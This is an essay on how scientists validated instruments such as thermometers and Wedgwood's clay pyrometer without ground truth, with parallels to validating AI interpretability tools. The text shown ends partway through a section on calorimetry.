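# How measurement instruments earned trust without ground truth, and what this means for AI interpretability

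## Checking an instrument when the true value is unknown

People usually check an instrument by measuring something whose value they already know. A shopkeeper, for example, tests a scale with a one-kilogram weight. The known value is called ground truth, meaning a correct answer that is available independently of the instrument being tested. The makers of the first thermometers had no ground truth for the temperatures between their fixed marks, because nobody had another way to measure temperature in degrees. The first microscope users could not check by eye what the lenses showed. Scientists still came to trust both instruments, mostly with good reason.

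Researchers in AI interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, now have a similar problem. They build tools that turn a network's internal numbers into statements about what the network represents, but they have no known correct answers to check those statements against. The history of measurement is an obvious place to look for reasons to trust such tools, though people disagree about how far the comparison with older instruments holds.

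Everyday speech often doesn't distinguish between an instrument's indication and a measurement outcome. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is an indication, a state of the instrument, while "The water is at 40 °C, give or take half a degree" is an outcome, a claim about the water. The philosopher Eran Tal, who sets out this distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, stresses that inferring an outcome from an indication requires assumptions about the instrument, the object and the surroundings. For example, a metal ruler lengthens as it warms, so a careful user corrects the reading with an equation for thermal expansion. That equation contains a constant, which somebody had to measure with other instruments and with some error. Two people with different assumptions can infer different outcomes from the same indication.

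Calibration establishes how an instrument's indications relate to the values of the thing measured. According to Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine, it is what turns a temperature sensor into a measuring instrument. In the easy case, the calibrator exposes the sensor to measurement standards, which are stable objects whose values are already established, and records the indication for each. But someone had to establish those values too, and the first people to do so had no earlier standard to use.

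### The circle

The lecture slides in NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, on the book of that name by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, explain the difficulty in four steps. Someone wants to measure a quantity X. They can't observe X directly, so they infer it from something they can observe, Y. The inference needs a law, X = f(Y). But no experiment can reveal the form of f, because the experimenter would need values of both X and Y, and X is unknown. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with laws).

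For a thermometer, X is temperature and Y is the height of a liquid in a tube. The simplest candidate for f is a straight line. The maker marks the height in melting ice as 0 and the height in boiling water as 100, and divides the distance between them evenly:

X = 100 × (Y − Y₀) / (Y₁₀₀ − Y₀)

Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water all agree at 0 and 100 degrees, because their makers set those two points and divided the scale evenly between them. They disagree in between. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. At most one of these liquids expands evenly with temperature. Finding out which one, if any, would require a list of true temperatures, which we could only make with a thermometer we already trusted.

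The same problem arises for quantities other than heat. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) gives the example of mass. A physicist who wants to test a theory of mass needs a reliable way to measure mass. But to judge whether a method is reliable, the physicist needs to know how mass relates to force and motion, which is what the theory is about.

Some circles of this sort are easy to break. A mercury thermometer works by expansion, so using one to test whether things expand when heated seems circular. Allan Franklin and his co-authors pointed out in 1989 that one can first calibrate it against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which works by pressure and does not presuppose that things expand when heated. This solves the problem for that experiment but not in general, because the gas thermometer needs its own f.

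Averaging the readings of several imperfect instruments helps when their errors point in different directions. But if all the instruments share a bias, they can agree closely and all be wrong, and comparing them won't reveal the bias.

### What philosophers have made of it

Operationalists escape the circle by denying that X is anything beyond the operations that measure it. Percy Bridgman, the Harvard physicist who founded operationalism, faced the problem in his own laboratory. As Chang recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had achieved before, and every known gauge broke down at those pressures, so he needed a new way to tell what pressure he had reached. In 1927 he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, a ruler and a pulse of light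 measure two different quantities, strictly "length-1" and "length-2". Bridgman let them share a name only as a practical convenience, so long as their results agree within experimental error wherever both methods work. The obvious problem with this view is that a method that defines its own quantity cannot be wrong about it, yet scientists regularly find faults in their methods.

Conventionalists separate the concept of a quantity from the operation that measures it, and say that people choose the link between them. Ernst Mach argued in 1896 that there is no fact about which liquid expands most evenly until someone picks a standard liquid, because "equal intervals of temperature" has no definite meaning before then. Hans Reichenbach made a similar argument about the assumption that a measuring rod keeps its length when moved. An undetectable force might stretch everything equally, so no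 experiment could confirm the assumption, and he concluded that it is a rule we adopt. Tal objects that scientists had much less freedom in choosing real standards. Physicists in the mid-nineteenth century settled on the expansion of air after detailed experiments on how reproducible the results were with different fluids. Standards also tend to improve gradually, which is odd if each one is just a new convention.

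For realists, measurement estimates a property that exists regardless of how, or whether, anyone measures it. Error is the difference between the measured value and the real one, and different methods agree because they respond to the same facts. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, defends a modest version of this view using Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance. Jean Perrin calculated it from Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny grains in a fluid. Robert Millikan used oil drops to measure the charge of one electron, then divided the charge of a mole of electrons by it; Brownian motion only added noise to his measurements. They got similar numbers. Both assumed that matter consists of particles, so Isaac does not count their agreement as evidence for that. But neither assumed the number, so he takes their agreement on it as evidence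 of a "fixed point" in the world. I do not see a way out of the circle here, and realism does not imply one, since someone can be sure that a true temperature exists and still not know which thermometer shows it.

Coherentists accept this circularity but deny that it is harmful. Chang and Bas van Fraassen argue that "what is temperature?" and "what counts as measuring temperature?" cannot be answered separately, so scientists work out both together. They start with a crude standard and use it to build a better one, which then corrects the first. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. He judges progress by scientists' own aims, such as consistency and precision, rather than by closeness to the truth, because he considers truth as correspondence to reality "beyond our reach".

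Tal's model-based account is closely related and describes how laboratories work today. Getting a measurement outcome from an instrument's indication requires a model, a simplified description of how the instrument, the object and the environment interact. *Calibration* (Tal 2017) treats calibration as building and testing such models. The outcomes are the ranges of values with which the models predict best and fit together best. Standards are useful for this but not strictly necessary. Official world time is set in much this way. It is a weighted average of many atomic clocks, none of which is correct by definition, and a clock gets more weight if it has matched earlier averages well. Accuracy, in this sense, is how narrow a range of values the evidence leaves open, which people can estimate without knowing the true value.

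These camps disagree about what a successful measurement is, but much less about what to do in the laboratory. Bridgman wanted agreement where methods overlap, realists explain that agreement by a common cause, and Chang and Tal make it part of their idea of success. The practical difference concerns shared bias. A realist can describe a case in which all the instruments agree and are wrong, which a strict operationalist has no way to state. Anyone who relies on an instrument should probably worry about this case too, whatever they think about true values, because a bias that no comparison has caught can still make a later prediction wrong.

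### Neural networks and claims about their insides

A neural network is a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers it multiplies and adds with are its parameters, or weights. A training procedure adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are good, so nobody writes them by hand. A language model is a neural network trained on text to produce text. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers only have to design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that result.

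When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these activations and the calculations connecting them mean. One common approach is to break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis.

A typical hypothesis might be that a certain pattern in the activations represents the language of the text. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle, which is the pattern of numbers, from the content, which is what the pattern represents (here, the language). In terms of the circle, the vehicle is Y, which researchers can observe, the content is X, and the interpretation is f. Testing the interpretation directly would require already knowing the content.

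Researchers can read every weight and activation of a model they have, run it again on the same input, or change one number and see what happens. Physicists never had this much access to a flask of hot water. The weights determine what the network computes, but knowing them doesn't settle what the computation means. Williams and colleagues ask what makes an internal state represent cats, as opposed to dogs or cat-shaped things. It might be the inputs that activate the state or the behaviour it leads to, and the right theory of content is still a matter of research.

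Sharkey and colleagues give the example of image models that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Suppose a researcher finds a unit in such a model that becomes active for photographs of fish. The unit might represent fish, fingers, or fish held in a hand. The weights give the exact strength of every connection to the unit, but no label for what it represents. Testing the unit on photographs of fish without hands would help a lot, but the researcher would still have to interpret the result. Researchers also have no agreed list of parts to label, since single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts.

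The companies that build the models are in the same position. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a tool that describes activations in plain English. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the company cannot directly check whether a description is accurate, because it does not know what the activation encodes.

It is tempting to fall back on whether a reading makes sense. A small network that learned modular addition shows why this is weak evidence. Modular addition is the arithmetic of clocks: on a twelve-hour dial, 9 plus 5 is 2. Asked how a network does this, most people would guess that it adds the digits and carries, as they would. The guess fits every correct answer the network gives, and it is wrong. Neel Nanda and his co-authors found in 2023 that the network uses a Fourier method. It represents each number as an angle, by way of sines and cosines, and adds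 two numbers by combining rotations, using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

where a and b are the two numbers and w sets how far round the circle each step goes. According to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect. The plausibility of "it carries" came from how humans do sums, and nothing in the training pushed the network towards the human way.

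Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, share this concern about all interpretation tools, which can produce plausible rationalisations that persuade people. They recommend that experts review results blind, with negative controls mixed in, which are items that a sound method should not single out. In a study of a heart disease, biologists reviewed a list of gene interactions without knowing which were an algorithm's top candidates and which were middling or random ones. If experts also find convincing explanations for the random entries, their approval of the others is weak evidence that the algorithm chose well.

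### Trust for a use

The question "Is this instrument valid?" is too coarse to help much. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) contrasts two accounts of validity from the theory of testing. On the correspondence account, validity is a property of the instrument or its outcomes, and holds, for example, because the attribute being measured causes the scores. On the argument-based account, which the psychometrician Michael Kane developed, validity is a property of a particular interpretation or use of a score, and anyone who wants to draw an inference from the score has to state the conditions under which it holds.

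Kane's approach suits instruments without ground truth because people can collect evidence for a limited use long before they can settle what the instrument measures. Warranted trust here means relying on an instrument for a stated use, within a tested range, backed by evidence about its errors. For example, doctors can trust a clinical thermometer to detect fever, within the few degrees over which living patients' temperatures vary, with an error of perhaps a tenth of a degree. They can't infer from that evidence how accurate the thermometer would be far outside that range, such as in boiling water.

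It is easy to forget that a measurement method works only within a limited range. Bridgman warned that "our verbal machinery has no built-in cutoff." The word "length" still sounds meaningful for distances at which no known way of measuring length works. Sanchez and Yu ask for tests on dozens of varied tasks, so that developers can establish where an interpretation method applies, and for trials in realistic settings with a known ground truth before anyone relies on the method in practice.

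An instrument can be imperfect, but its users need to understand its errors. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) makes this point about measures in social science, such as indices of economic policy uncertainty. Researchers cannot show that a measure captures a hidden concept perfectly, but they can check it against explicit criteria, find out how far it departs from them, and correct the estimates for systematic error. How much error is tolerable then depends on the use. An interpretability tool that is wrong a third of the time might still be good at suggesting hypotheses for a researcher to test, but it would be a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

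Scientists without ground truth have relied on five kinds of evidence about such errors. Comparability means that instruments of one type agree in the same situation, a test that the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault applied to thermometers in the 1840s. Convergence is agreement between methods that work in different ways, like Perrin's and Millikan's. In an intervention, the experimenter changes the object and checks whether the indications, or the object's behaviour, change as the interpretation predicts. A planted signal is a known one that someone adds to the system, preferably without telling the analysts, to see whether the instrument detects it. In iteration, scientists use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to find the first one's errors.

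## Thermometers between freezing and boiling

In *An Account of Several Experiments* (1693), the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that nobody could say what the degrees on a thermometer meant, because every workman marked his instruments by his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another". A record of the heat on a summer's day was therefore useful only to people who owned a thermometer of the same make.

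Halley had also compared how liquids expand. He put water, mercury and alcohol in separate glass bulbs with long, narrow necks, and heated each bulb in a pan of water over a fire. The water in the bulb hardly rose while the pan was warm, then rose quickly once the pan boiled. The mercury started rising straight away and had nearly finished rising before the pan boiled. The alcohol rose slowly, sped up, and began to boil at a temperature he could almost bear to touch. Halley concluded that no liquid expands in proportion to heat, so a tube divided into equal parts is not a proper standard. (Strictly, his results show that at most one of the three liquids expands in proportion to heat.) He preferred air because it expands a lot, responds to slight warmth and keeps its springiness for years. Those are good practical reasons, but they don't show that air expands in proportion to heat.

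### Finding a temperature that stays the same

Makers in different cities could at least share some marks on the scale if they found fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. The NYU slides list proposals including the first night frost, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water in which someone could hold a hand still. In the mid-eighteenth century there were still around 30 temperature scales with various fixed points, according to *Anders Celsius and the fixed points of the Celsius scale*.

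Checking whether a fixed point is fixed doesn't require a thermometer with degrees. A thermoscope, which shows only whether one thing is hotter than another, is enough. Halley noticed that his alcohol began to bubble when it reached a certain mark on the neck of its vessel, and did so again at the same mark after he cooled and reheated it. People trusted thermoscopes because the readings mostly agreed with the feeling of hot and cold, although people could also use them to correct that feeling. If someone has had one hand in hot water and the other in cold, lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while a thermoscope in the lukewarm water stays at the same level.

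By the 1770s British makers agreed to label the melting point of ice 32 °F and the boiling point of water 212 °F, but they disagreed on where to mark 212. In 1776 the Royal Society of London appointed a committee of seven, including the chemist Henry Cavendish and the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc, to resolve the disagreement. In *The Report of the Committee Appointed by the Royal Society* (1777), Heberden, Planta and colleagues compared thermometers by several makers and found boiling points as much as 3¼ °F apart.

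They identified two main causes. One was air pressure: when the barometer rises from 29.5 to 30.5 inches, water boils about 1.6 °F hotter. The other was that some makers heated only the bulb, which left the mercury in the stem cooler and therefore shorter. The committee worked out how much this matters. Mercury expands by about 1/11,500 of its volume per degree Fahrenheit, so if 180 degrees' worth of mercury sits in the stem and is 100 degrees cooler than the bulb, the reading is too low by

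180 × 100 / 11,500 ≈ 1.6 °F

Their remedy was a covered metal pot. The thermometer went through the lid, with its bulb in the steam above the water and nearly all of its mercury inside the pot. The committee found that the speed of boiling and the depth of the water made almost no difference to readings taken in steam. They told makers to mark the boiling point this way when the barometer stood at 29.8 inches. Trials on different days still disagreed by up to a quarter of a degree, occasionally more, and the committee admitted that they did "not at all know" why.

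An error of that size was tolerable for most purposes. The committee pointed out that even the old disagreements hardly affected weather records, because an error at the boiling point shrinks as the temperature falls towards freezing. A thermometer that is three degrees out at 212 °F is one degree out at 92 °F, a third of the way from freezing to boiling.

The temperature of boiling water turned out to vary much more than that of the committee's steam. De Luc suspected that dissolved air made water boil early, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out. The purified water reached 112.2 °C before it exploded into vapour. *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (Chang, 2007) traces the experiments that followed. In the 1810s Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that water boiled at 101.2 °C in a glass vessel and at 100 °C in a metal one, and by 1869 Georg Krebs had heated liquid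 water to an estimated 200 °C at ordinary pressure. Chang repeated some of the older experiments and easily found differences of 3 °C between vessels. Water without dissolved air reached 108 or 109 °C before it burst.

The people who discovered all this used thermometers whose makers had assumed that water boils at one temperature. Chang explains why those thermometers were still good enough in the University of Cambridge's *If the boiling point is indefinite, how can thermometers be made?* The most extreme temperatures occur before boiling starts, and the water cools as soon as it boils steadily. Ordinary water also contains plenty of air, and ordinary pots are a little rough or dirty, which helps the water boil normally. Makers who didn't purify anything therefore got a fairly steady boiling point. Using steam removed most of the remaining variation.

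Cavendish and De Luc never agreed on why steam should be steadier. Cavendish argued that a bubble rising through overheated water cannot stay hotter than the boiling point, because water evaporating into it takes up heat. De Luc objected that steam and water mix so thoroughly before separating that each should affect the other's temperature. He accepted the procedure anyway, because the readings were steady. In 1842 François Marcet confirmed that steam from water at over 105 °C was only a few tenths of a degree above 100. But in 1880–81 the Scottish meteorologist John Aitken found that steam can cool well below its usual condensing temperature without turning to water if the air contains no dust. The University of Cambridge's *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?*, also by Chang, attributes the steam method's success partly to luck, because air is nearly always dusty and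 nobody had thought of filtering it. The committee's trials were good evidence for the conditions they had varied, which did not include dust.

### De Luc's mixtures and the trouble with heat

Two fixed points don't determine the temperatures in between, where mercury, alcohol and water thermometers disagree. The water thermometer lags most at the cold end, reading 5 °C when mercury reads 25 °C and 57 °C when mercury reads 75 °C. This slow start matches what Halley had seen in his pan.

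De Luc thought he could find out which liquid was right by making samples of water whose temperature he could calculate. If someone mixes equal weights of water at 0 and at 100 degrees, and no heat escapes, the mixture should be at 50. Three parts of boiling water to one part of ice-cold water should give 75. In general, for weights m₁ and m₂ at temperatures t₁ and t₂:

t = (m₁t₁ + m₂t₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

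According to the Encyclopædia Britannica, Carlo Renaldini of Padua suggested in 1694 that thermometers be graduated using mixtures of ice-cold and boiling water. De Luc turned the idea into a test of thermometer liquids. He divided the interval from melting ice to boiling water into 80 degrees and used z for the unknown amount of heat in ice-cold water. The value of z doesn't affect the test, because equal parts of water at z and z + 80 make a mixture at z + 40, halfway between the fixed points.

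In a mixture at a calculated 40 degrees, De Luc's mercury thermometer read 38.6, while his olive oil thermometer read 37.8, his alcohol thermometer 33.7 and his water thermometer 19.2. Mercury came closest of the seven liquids he listed, and he wrote that nature had surely given us this mineral for making thermometers. Even by his own test, though, mercury was imperfect, moving 4.6 degrees near freezing and 5.3 near boiling for each 5-degree step in the calculated temperature.

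The method assumes that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree whether it is cold or hot. In other words, its specific heat must be constant. To see why this matters, write c₁ for the average specific heat of the cold half as it warms up to the final temperature t, and c₂ for that of the hot half as it cools down to t. On De Luc's scale, the heat that one half gains equals the heat that the other loses when

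c₁ × t = c₂ × (80 − t)

If c₁ and c₂ are equal, t is 40. But if cold water needed about 7 per cent more heat per degree than hot water, t would be 38.6, which is what the mercury thermometer showed. De Luc's measurement therefore fits two explanations equally well. Either water has a constant specific heat and mercury expands unevenly, or cold water needs more heat per degree and the mercury thermometer was accurate at that point, so the mixture was at 38.6 degrees.

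John Dalton, the English chemist, thought that the specific heat did vary. He belonged to a school that treated heat as a substance, called caloric. In this view, a body's heat capacity was like the width of a bucket, and its temperature was like the level of caloric inside, which rises if the bucket gets narrower. Hot and cold water shrink slightly when mixed. Dalton argued that this lowers their capacity, so the mixture must be hotter than De Luc had calculated. Until someone settled the matter, he wrote in 1808, "it is of little use to mix water of 32° and 212°".

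The French mineralogist René-Just Haüy reached the opposite conclusion from a different theory of caloric. He supposed that some of the caloric entering a body expands it without warming it, and that expansion takes more caloric at low temperatures. On his account, De Luc's mixtures were cooler than calculated. Measuring the specific heat of water at various temperatures would have decided between the two theories, but nobody could do that without a trusted thermometer. Later measurements showed that the specific heat varies by only about 1 per cent between freezing and boiling. De Luc's assumption was therefore nearly right, and most of the mercury's apparent shortfall probably came from something else, perhaps heat lost during the mixing.

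Many physicists hoped that gases would be simpler. In 1802 Gay-Lussac and Dalton both reported that all gases expand by the same fraction for the same rise in temperature. The molecules of a gas hardly attract one another, so it seemed natural that its volume should depend on heat alone. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to derive the result. Let ρ be the density of a gas and c the caloric in each molecule. Laplace attributed pressure to the repulsion between the caloric in different molecules, which gave him P = K₁ρ²c². He identified temperature with the density of the free caloric in the space between the molecules, which gave T = K₂ρc². Dividing the first equation by the second removes c:

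P = (K₁/K₂) × ρT

At constant pressure, density must then fall in proportion as temperature rises, so the volume of the gas grows evenly. This is close to the modern gas law, although physicists later abandoned caloric. But Laplace's contemporaries couldn't observe the caloric in a molecule, so the derivation gave them little reason to trust an air thermometer if they didn't already believe the theory. Chang also finds a gap in the simpler argument, since a gas's volume could depend only on temperature and still not increase linearly with it.

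### Regnault's comparisons

In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault stopped trying to prove that any substance expands evenly and set a weaker requirement, which he called comparability. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must agree with each other when they are in the same place. Regnault could test for this agreement without knowing any true temperatures.

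Mercury thermometers failed because the height of the mercury depends on how much both the mercury and the glass around it expand, and different kinds of glass expand differently. Regnault's thermometers all agreed at 0 and 100 °C, where he had set them, but their readings diverged as they got hotter.

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Mercury in green glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
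|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 150.30 | 149.80 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 200.80 | 199.70 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 251.85 | 250.05 |
| 300 | 305.72 | – | 301.08 |
| 350 | 360.50 | – | 354.00 |

The evidence against mercury is the 6.5-degree gap between 360.50 and 354.00 in the last row, which would be there whatever the air thermometer read. The air temperatures in the left-hand column only label the rows. Regnault was not judging mercury by how far it departed from air, which would have begged the question.

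Regnault's air thermometers held air at a nearly constant volume and measured its pressure. He divided the rise in pressure between the two fixed points into equal degrees, as other makers divided the rise of a liquid, and made corrections, such as one for the swelling of the glass. To test comparability, he varied the density of the air. One thermometer started at a pressure of 762.75 millimetres of mercury at 0 °C, another at 583.07. At the hottest point of the comparison they read 339.68 and 339.39, a difference of 0.29 degrees, and at lower temperatures they were closer. The old textbook *High Temperatures* reports another of his comparisons, in which one thermometer held air about twice as dense as the other and they read 324.33 and 324.20.

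Regnault marked each instrument at both fixed points, so he did not need anyone else's figure for how much air expands. The standard figure had been wrong for decades, as the editor's introduction to *The Expansion of Gases by Heat* (Dalton, Gay-Lussac and colleagues, 1902), a collection of the classic papers, explains. Gay-Lussac had put the expansion at 0.00375 of the volume at 0 °C for each degree, and Dalton said that he had got the same figure. Pierre Dulong and Alexis Petit apparently relied on it when they compared mercury with air, and so exaggerated the difference between the two. Fredrik Rudberg, who was measuring the melting points of metals, noticed that if the figure was right, glass must expand implausibly fast at high temperatures. He measured the expansion of air again and got between 0.00364 and 0.00365. Regnault's value was about 0.003665, so the figure on which Gay-Lussac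 and Dalton, both respected chemists, had agreed was more than 2 per cent too high.

Not every gas gave the same temperatures as air. Regnault filled one thermometer with sulphur dioxide. It matched the air thermometer at 97.56 °C, but read 194.21 when the air thermometer read 195.42, and 317.73 when the air thermometer read 320.68, a difference of almost 3 degrees. Hydrogen and carbon dioxide stayed within about 0.2 degrees of air. Regnault attributed such small differences to experimental error and adopted air as his standard for temperatures above 100 °C.

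### Why the test needs so little theory

Comparability depends on the assumption that a real physical property cannot have two different values at the same place and time. Chang calls this the principle of single value. If two thermometers in the same bath read 360.5 and 354.0, at least one of them is wrong. Without the principle, both could be right, and Regnault could learn nothing from the disagreement.

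Chang does not think that logic or experience can establish the principle. Experience seems unable to count against it, because people who see two thermometers disagree always blame the thermometers rather than conclude that the water has two temperatures at once. He regards the principle as part of what we mean by calling something real, but he grants that such assumptions could be false. It is still much safer than assuming that specific heat is constant, and Dalton and Haüy, who disagreed about nearly everything else here, would both have accepted it.

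Regnault's test is an example of what Chang calls minimalist overdetermination. Overdetermination means finding the same quantity in several ways under a set of assumptions. If the results agree, that supports the assumptions. It is minimalist when the experimenter has removed every assumption the comparison doesn't need. This helps with a problem described by the physicist Pierre Duhem, that an experiment tests a group of hypotheses together and does not show which one is wrong. When De Luc's thermometer read 38.6 in a mixture that was supposed to be at 40, he could blame the mercury, the specific heat of the water or an escape of heat. When two mercury thermometers disagree in a well-stirred bath, little except the thermometers could be at fault.

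Regnault needed to know the temperature of the air in the thin tubes connecting the bulb to the pressure gauge, and he measured it with mercury thermometers, which he had just discredited. According to the NYU slides, Chang considers this legitimate for several reasons. The tubes held very little air, so an error in its temperature hardly affected the result. They were also at low temperatures, where mercury thermometers agree well with each other and with air thermometers. And Regnault tested the final readings, regardless of how he had obtained them.

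The small amount of air is the strongest of these reasons. *High Temperatures* gives 0.3 degrees as the largest disagreement between mercury thermometers below 100 °C. If the tubes held 2 per cent of the air, an error of that size would change a reading near 350 °C by only about a hundredth of a degree. The appeal to final readings is weaker than it looks, because if two air thermometers have similar tubes and the same error in their mercury readings, both results shift by the same amount and comparing them cannot reveal the error. Regnault could accept this risk because the small amount of air kept any such shift tiny.

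### What agreement left open

Regnault had shown that air thermometers are consistent, but not that they are correct. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026), stresses that Regnault could always have varied something else, and that deciding when to stop took trained judgement. Whether a type of thermometer is consistent also depends on how broadly the type is defined. "Mercury in glass" fails the test, but "mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal" might have passed if Regnault had been willing to define temperature by a single factory's product.

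Regnault was lucky to get a clear answer. Chang points out that no type of thermometer might have passed the comparability test, or that several might have passed and disagreed with each other, in which case comparability could not have settled which was right. The sulphur dioxide thermometer illustrates the difficulty. *High Temperatures* attributes its drift to the gas expanding less per degree as it gets hotter, but those degrees come from an air thermometer. Someone who took sulphur dioxide as the standard could equally say that air expands more per degree as it gets hotter. In Regnault's favor, hydrogen and carbon dioxide agreed with air, and sulphur dioxide was known to liquefy easily and to behave unlike the other gases. This is a reasonable argument for air, but it goes beyond comparability.

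He could establish agreement among the other gases only to the precision of his apparatus. Later in the century Pierre Chappuis, working with much greater precision at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris, found that hydrogen, nitrogen and carbon dioxide thermometers differ systematically even between 0 and 100 °C. Nitrogen and hydrogen differed by about a hundredth of a degree, and nitrogen and carbon dioxide by up to six hundredths. The Bureau had to choose one gas, and settled on hydrogen at a specified starting pressure.

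Comparability also cannot show that a scale is even, which was the question De Luc had set out to answer. Suppose someone replaced each reading t on every air thermometer in Regnault's laboratory with t²/100. The new scale would still give 0 at the freezing point and 100 at the boiling point, and any thermometers that had agreed exactly would still do so. But a reading of 50 degrees would become 25, and equal steps on the old scale would be unequal on the new one. Comparing air thermometers with each other gives no reason to prefer either scale. That reason came later from thermodynamics, when James Joule and William Thomson established, as *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* notes, that Regnault's air thermometers agreed in practice with Thomson's absolute scale.

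## Temperature beyond the range of ordinary thermometers

Regnault's comparisons stopped at about 340 °C. Mercury thermometers work only between about −39 °C, where mercury freezes, and 357 °C, where it boils. People also wanted to measure temperatures outside this range, such as those in a pottery kiln or a Siberian winter.

A thermometer can fail outside its range without looking broken. Johann Gmelin, who explored Siberia between 1733 and 1743, recorded −120 °F and trusted the figure because a thermometer was "not subject to the same deception as the senses". According to the NYU slides, his mercury had frozen. In 1759–60, Joseph Adam Braun of St Petersburg saw mercury freeze in a mixture of nitric acid and snow. Thomas Hutchins measured mercury's freezing point in 1781–82 at Fort Albany in northern Canada. He put a mercury thermometer inside a cylinder of mercury and cooled them together.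 The mercury in the cylinder froze first, while the mercury in the thermometer was still liquid and read −40 °F.

Hutchins had to assume that mercury contracts evenly all the way down to its freezing point. In 1837 the French physicist Claude Pouillet measured mercury's freezing point with a thermocouple, a junction of two metals that produces an electric current when heated, which he had compared with an air thermometer. He got −40.5 °C (−40.9 °F), and six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that. Air, alcohol and electric currents have little in common, so their agreement was good evidence that mercury thermometers are still fairly accurate just above mercury's freezing point. Alcohol thermometers could not provide the same check in a kiln, because the heat would have destroyed them.

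### Wedgwood's clay pieces

In 1782 the English potter Josiah Wedgwood proposed measuring the heat of kilns by how much clay shrinks when fired, since the shrinkage is permanent. The Royal Society's *Degrees Wedgwood* (2023) explains that he moulded small pieces of clay to fit the widest part of a tapering brass gauge. After firing, a piece slid further down the gauge, and the mark where it stopped gave the heat in degrees Wedgwood (°W).

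Wedgwood's scale started at red heat, well above the boiling point of mercury, so nobody knew how its degrees converted to Fahrenheit. *An Attempt to Compare and Connect the Thermometer for Strong Fire* (1784) describes how he tried to connect the two scales using a piece of silver, which expands when heated. He put the silver in a second tapering gauge, made of clay and charcoal, and set its zero at 50 °F. In boiling water the silver expanded by 8 gauge degrees, so each gauge degree equalled 162/8, or 20¼ °F. At the boiling point of mercury, which he took to be 600 °F, it had expanded by 27½ gauge degrees, which made each one equal to 20 °F. The two results agreed better than he had hoped, and he used 20 from then on.

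He then heated the silver and some clay pieces together in a large oven, at two different red heats:

2¼ °W: 66 × 20 + 50 = 1370 °F

6¼ °W: 92 × 20 + 50 = 1890 °F

Four of his degrees therefore covered 520 °F, so each equaled 130 °F and his zero was at 1077½ °F. He extended this rule to the end of his gauge, at 240 °W or 32,277 °F. By this rule, the greatest heat he had produced in his furnace was 21,877 °F, about twice the temperature of the Sun's surface.

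Wedgwood's second point was already wrong, because he put a piece of still-solid silver at 1890 °F and silver melts at 1763 °F by today's value. But the clay caused much larger errors. Any two points lie on a straight line, so his two could not show whether clay shrinks evenly, yet he extended a four-degree interval to sixty times its length. Going by his readings and today's melting points, one Wedgwood degree equals about 26 °F between red heat and the melting of silver, but only about 2 °F between the melting of gold and that of cast iron, so no single conversion rate could have worked. The clay pieces also put the melting point of copper one Wedgwood degree below that of silver, when it is more than 200 °F above. A wrong conversion rate can't explain that, because it would not change the order.

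Wedgwood wrote that several other trials gave nearly the same results, so he had little fear of a serious error. Repeating the trials could reveal an accident in one of them, but not an error in the assumption they all relied on, that silver expands evenly.

Wedgwood hoped to confirm his results "upon a different principle" by using an ice calorimeter. Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace had recently described this instrument, which measures the heat in an object by how much ice it melts. He started with a clay piece heated in boiling water, and in three trials it yielded 22 grains of water, then 12, then less than three drops. The ice was soaking up the meltwater, and some of the water was freezing again. To his "great mortification", he gave up and published the conversion without the check.

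Wedgwood's pyrometer remained useful to him because he could compare two firings without knowing either temperature in Fahrenheit. Linda Hall Library's *Josiah Wedgwood* argues that his overestimates hardly mattered for this reason. *Josiah Wedgwood (1730–95), Scientist* defends his investigations as scientific against the historian Neil McKendrick, who had cited the failed calibration as a reason to doubt them. Both sources seem right about the work in Wedgwood's own factory. Other people had more trouble because they found it hard to make clay pieces that shrank like his.

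### The rival methods

Other investigators tried to measure high temperatures. Some let a hot object cool until a mercury thermometer could measure it, then calculated its original temperature from the cooling time, which required knowing how fast hotter objects cool. Some measured the expansion of a metal, often platinum, and assumed that it expands evenly with temperature. Air pyrometers relied on the same assumption about air. Their ordinary glass bulbs softened at these temperatures, so James Prinsep made a bulb out of gold and Pouillet made one out of platinum.

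Calorimetry measured the heat a hot object gave up to ice or cold water. If an object of mass m melts a mass M of ice, and each gram of ice takes an amount of heat L to melt, the object's starting temperature in °C was

t = LM / (cm)

where c is the object's specific heat. Experimenters knew c only at low temperatures. If a metal takes 30 per cent more heat per degree, on average, over the full range, this formula gives a temperature 30 per cent too high.

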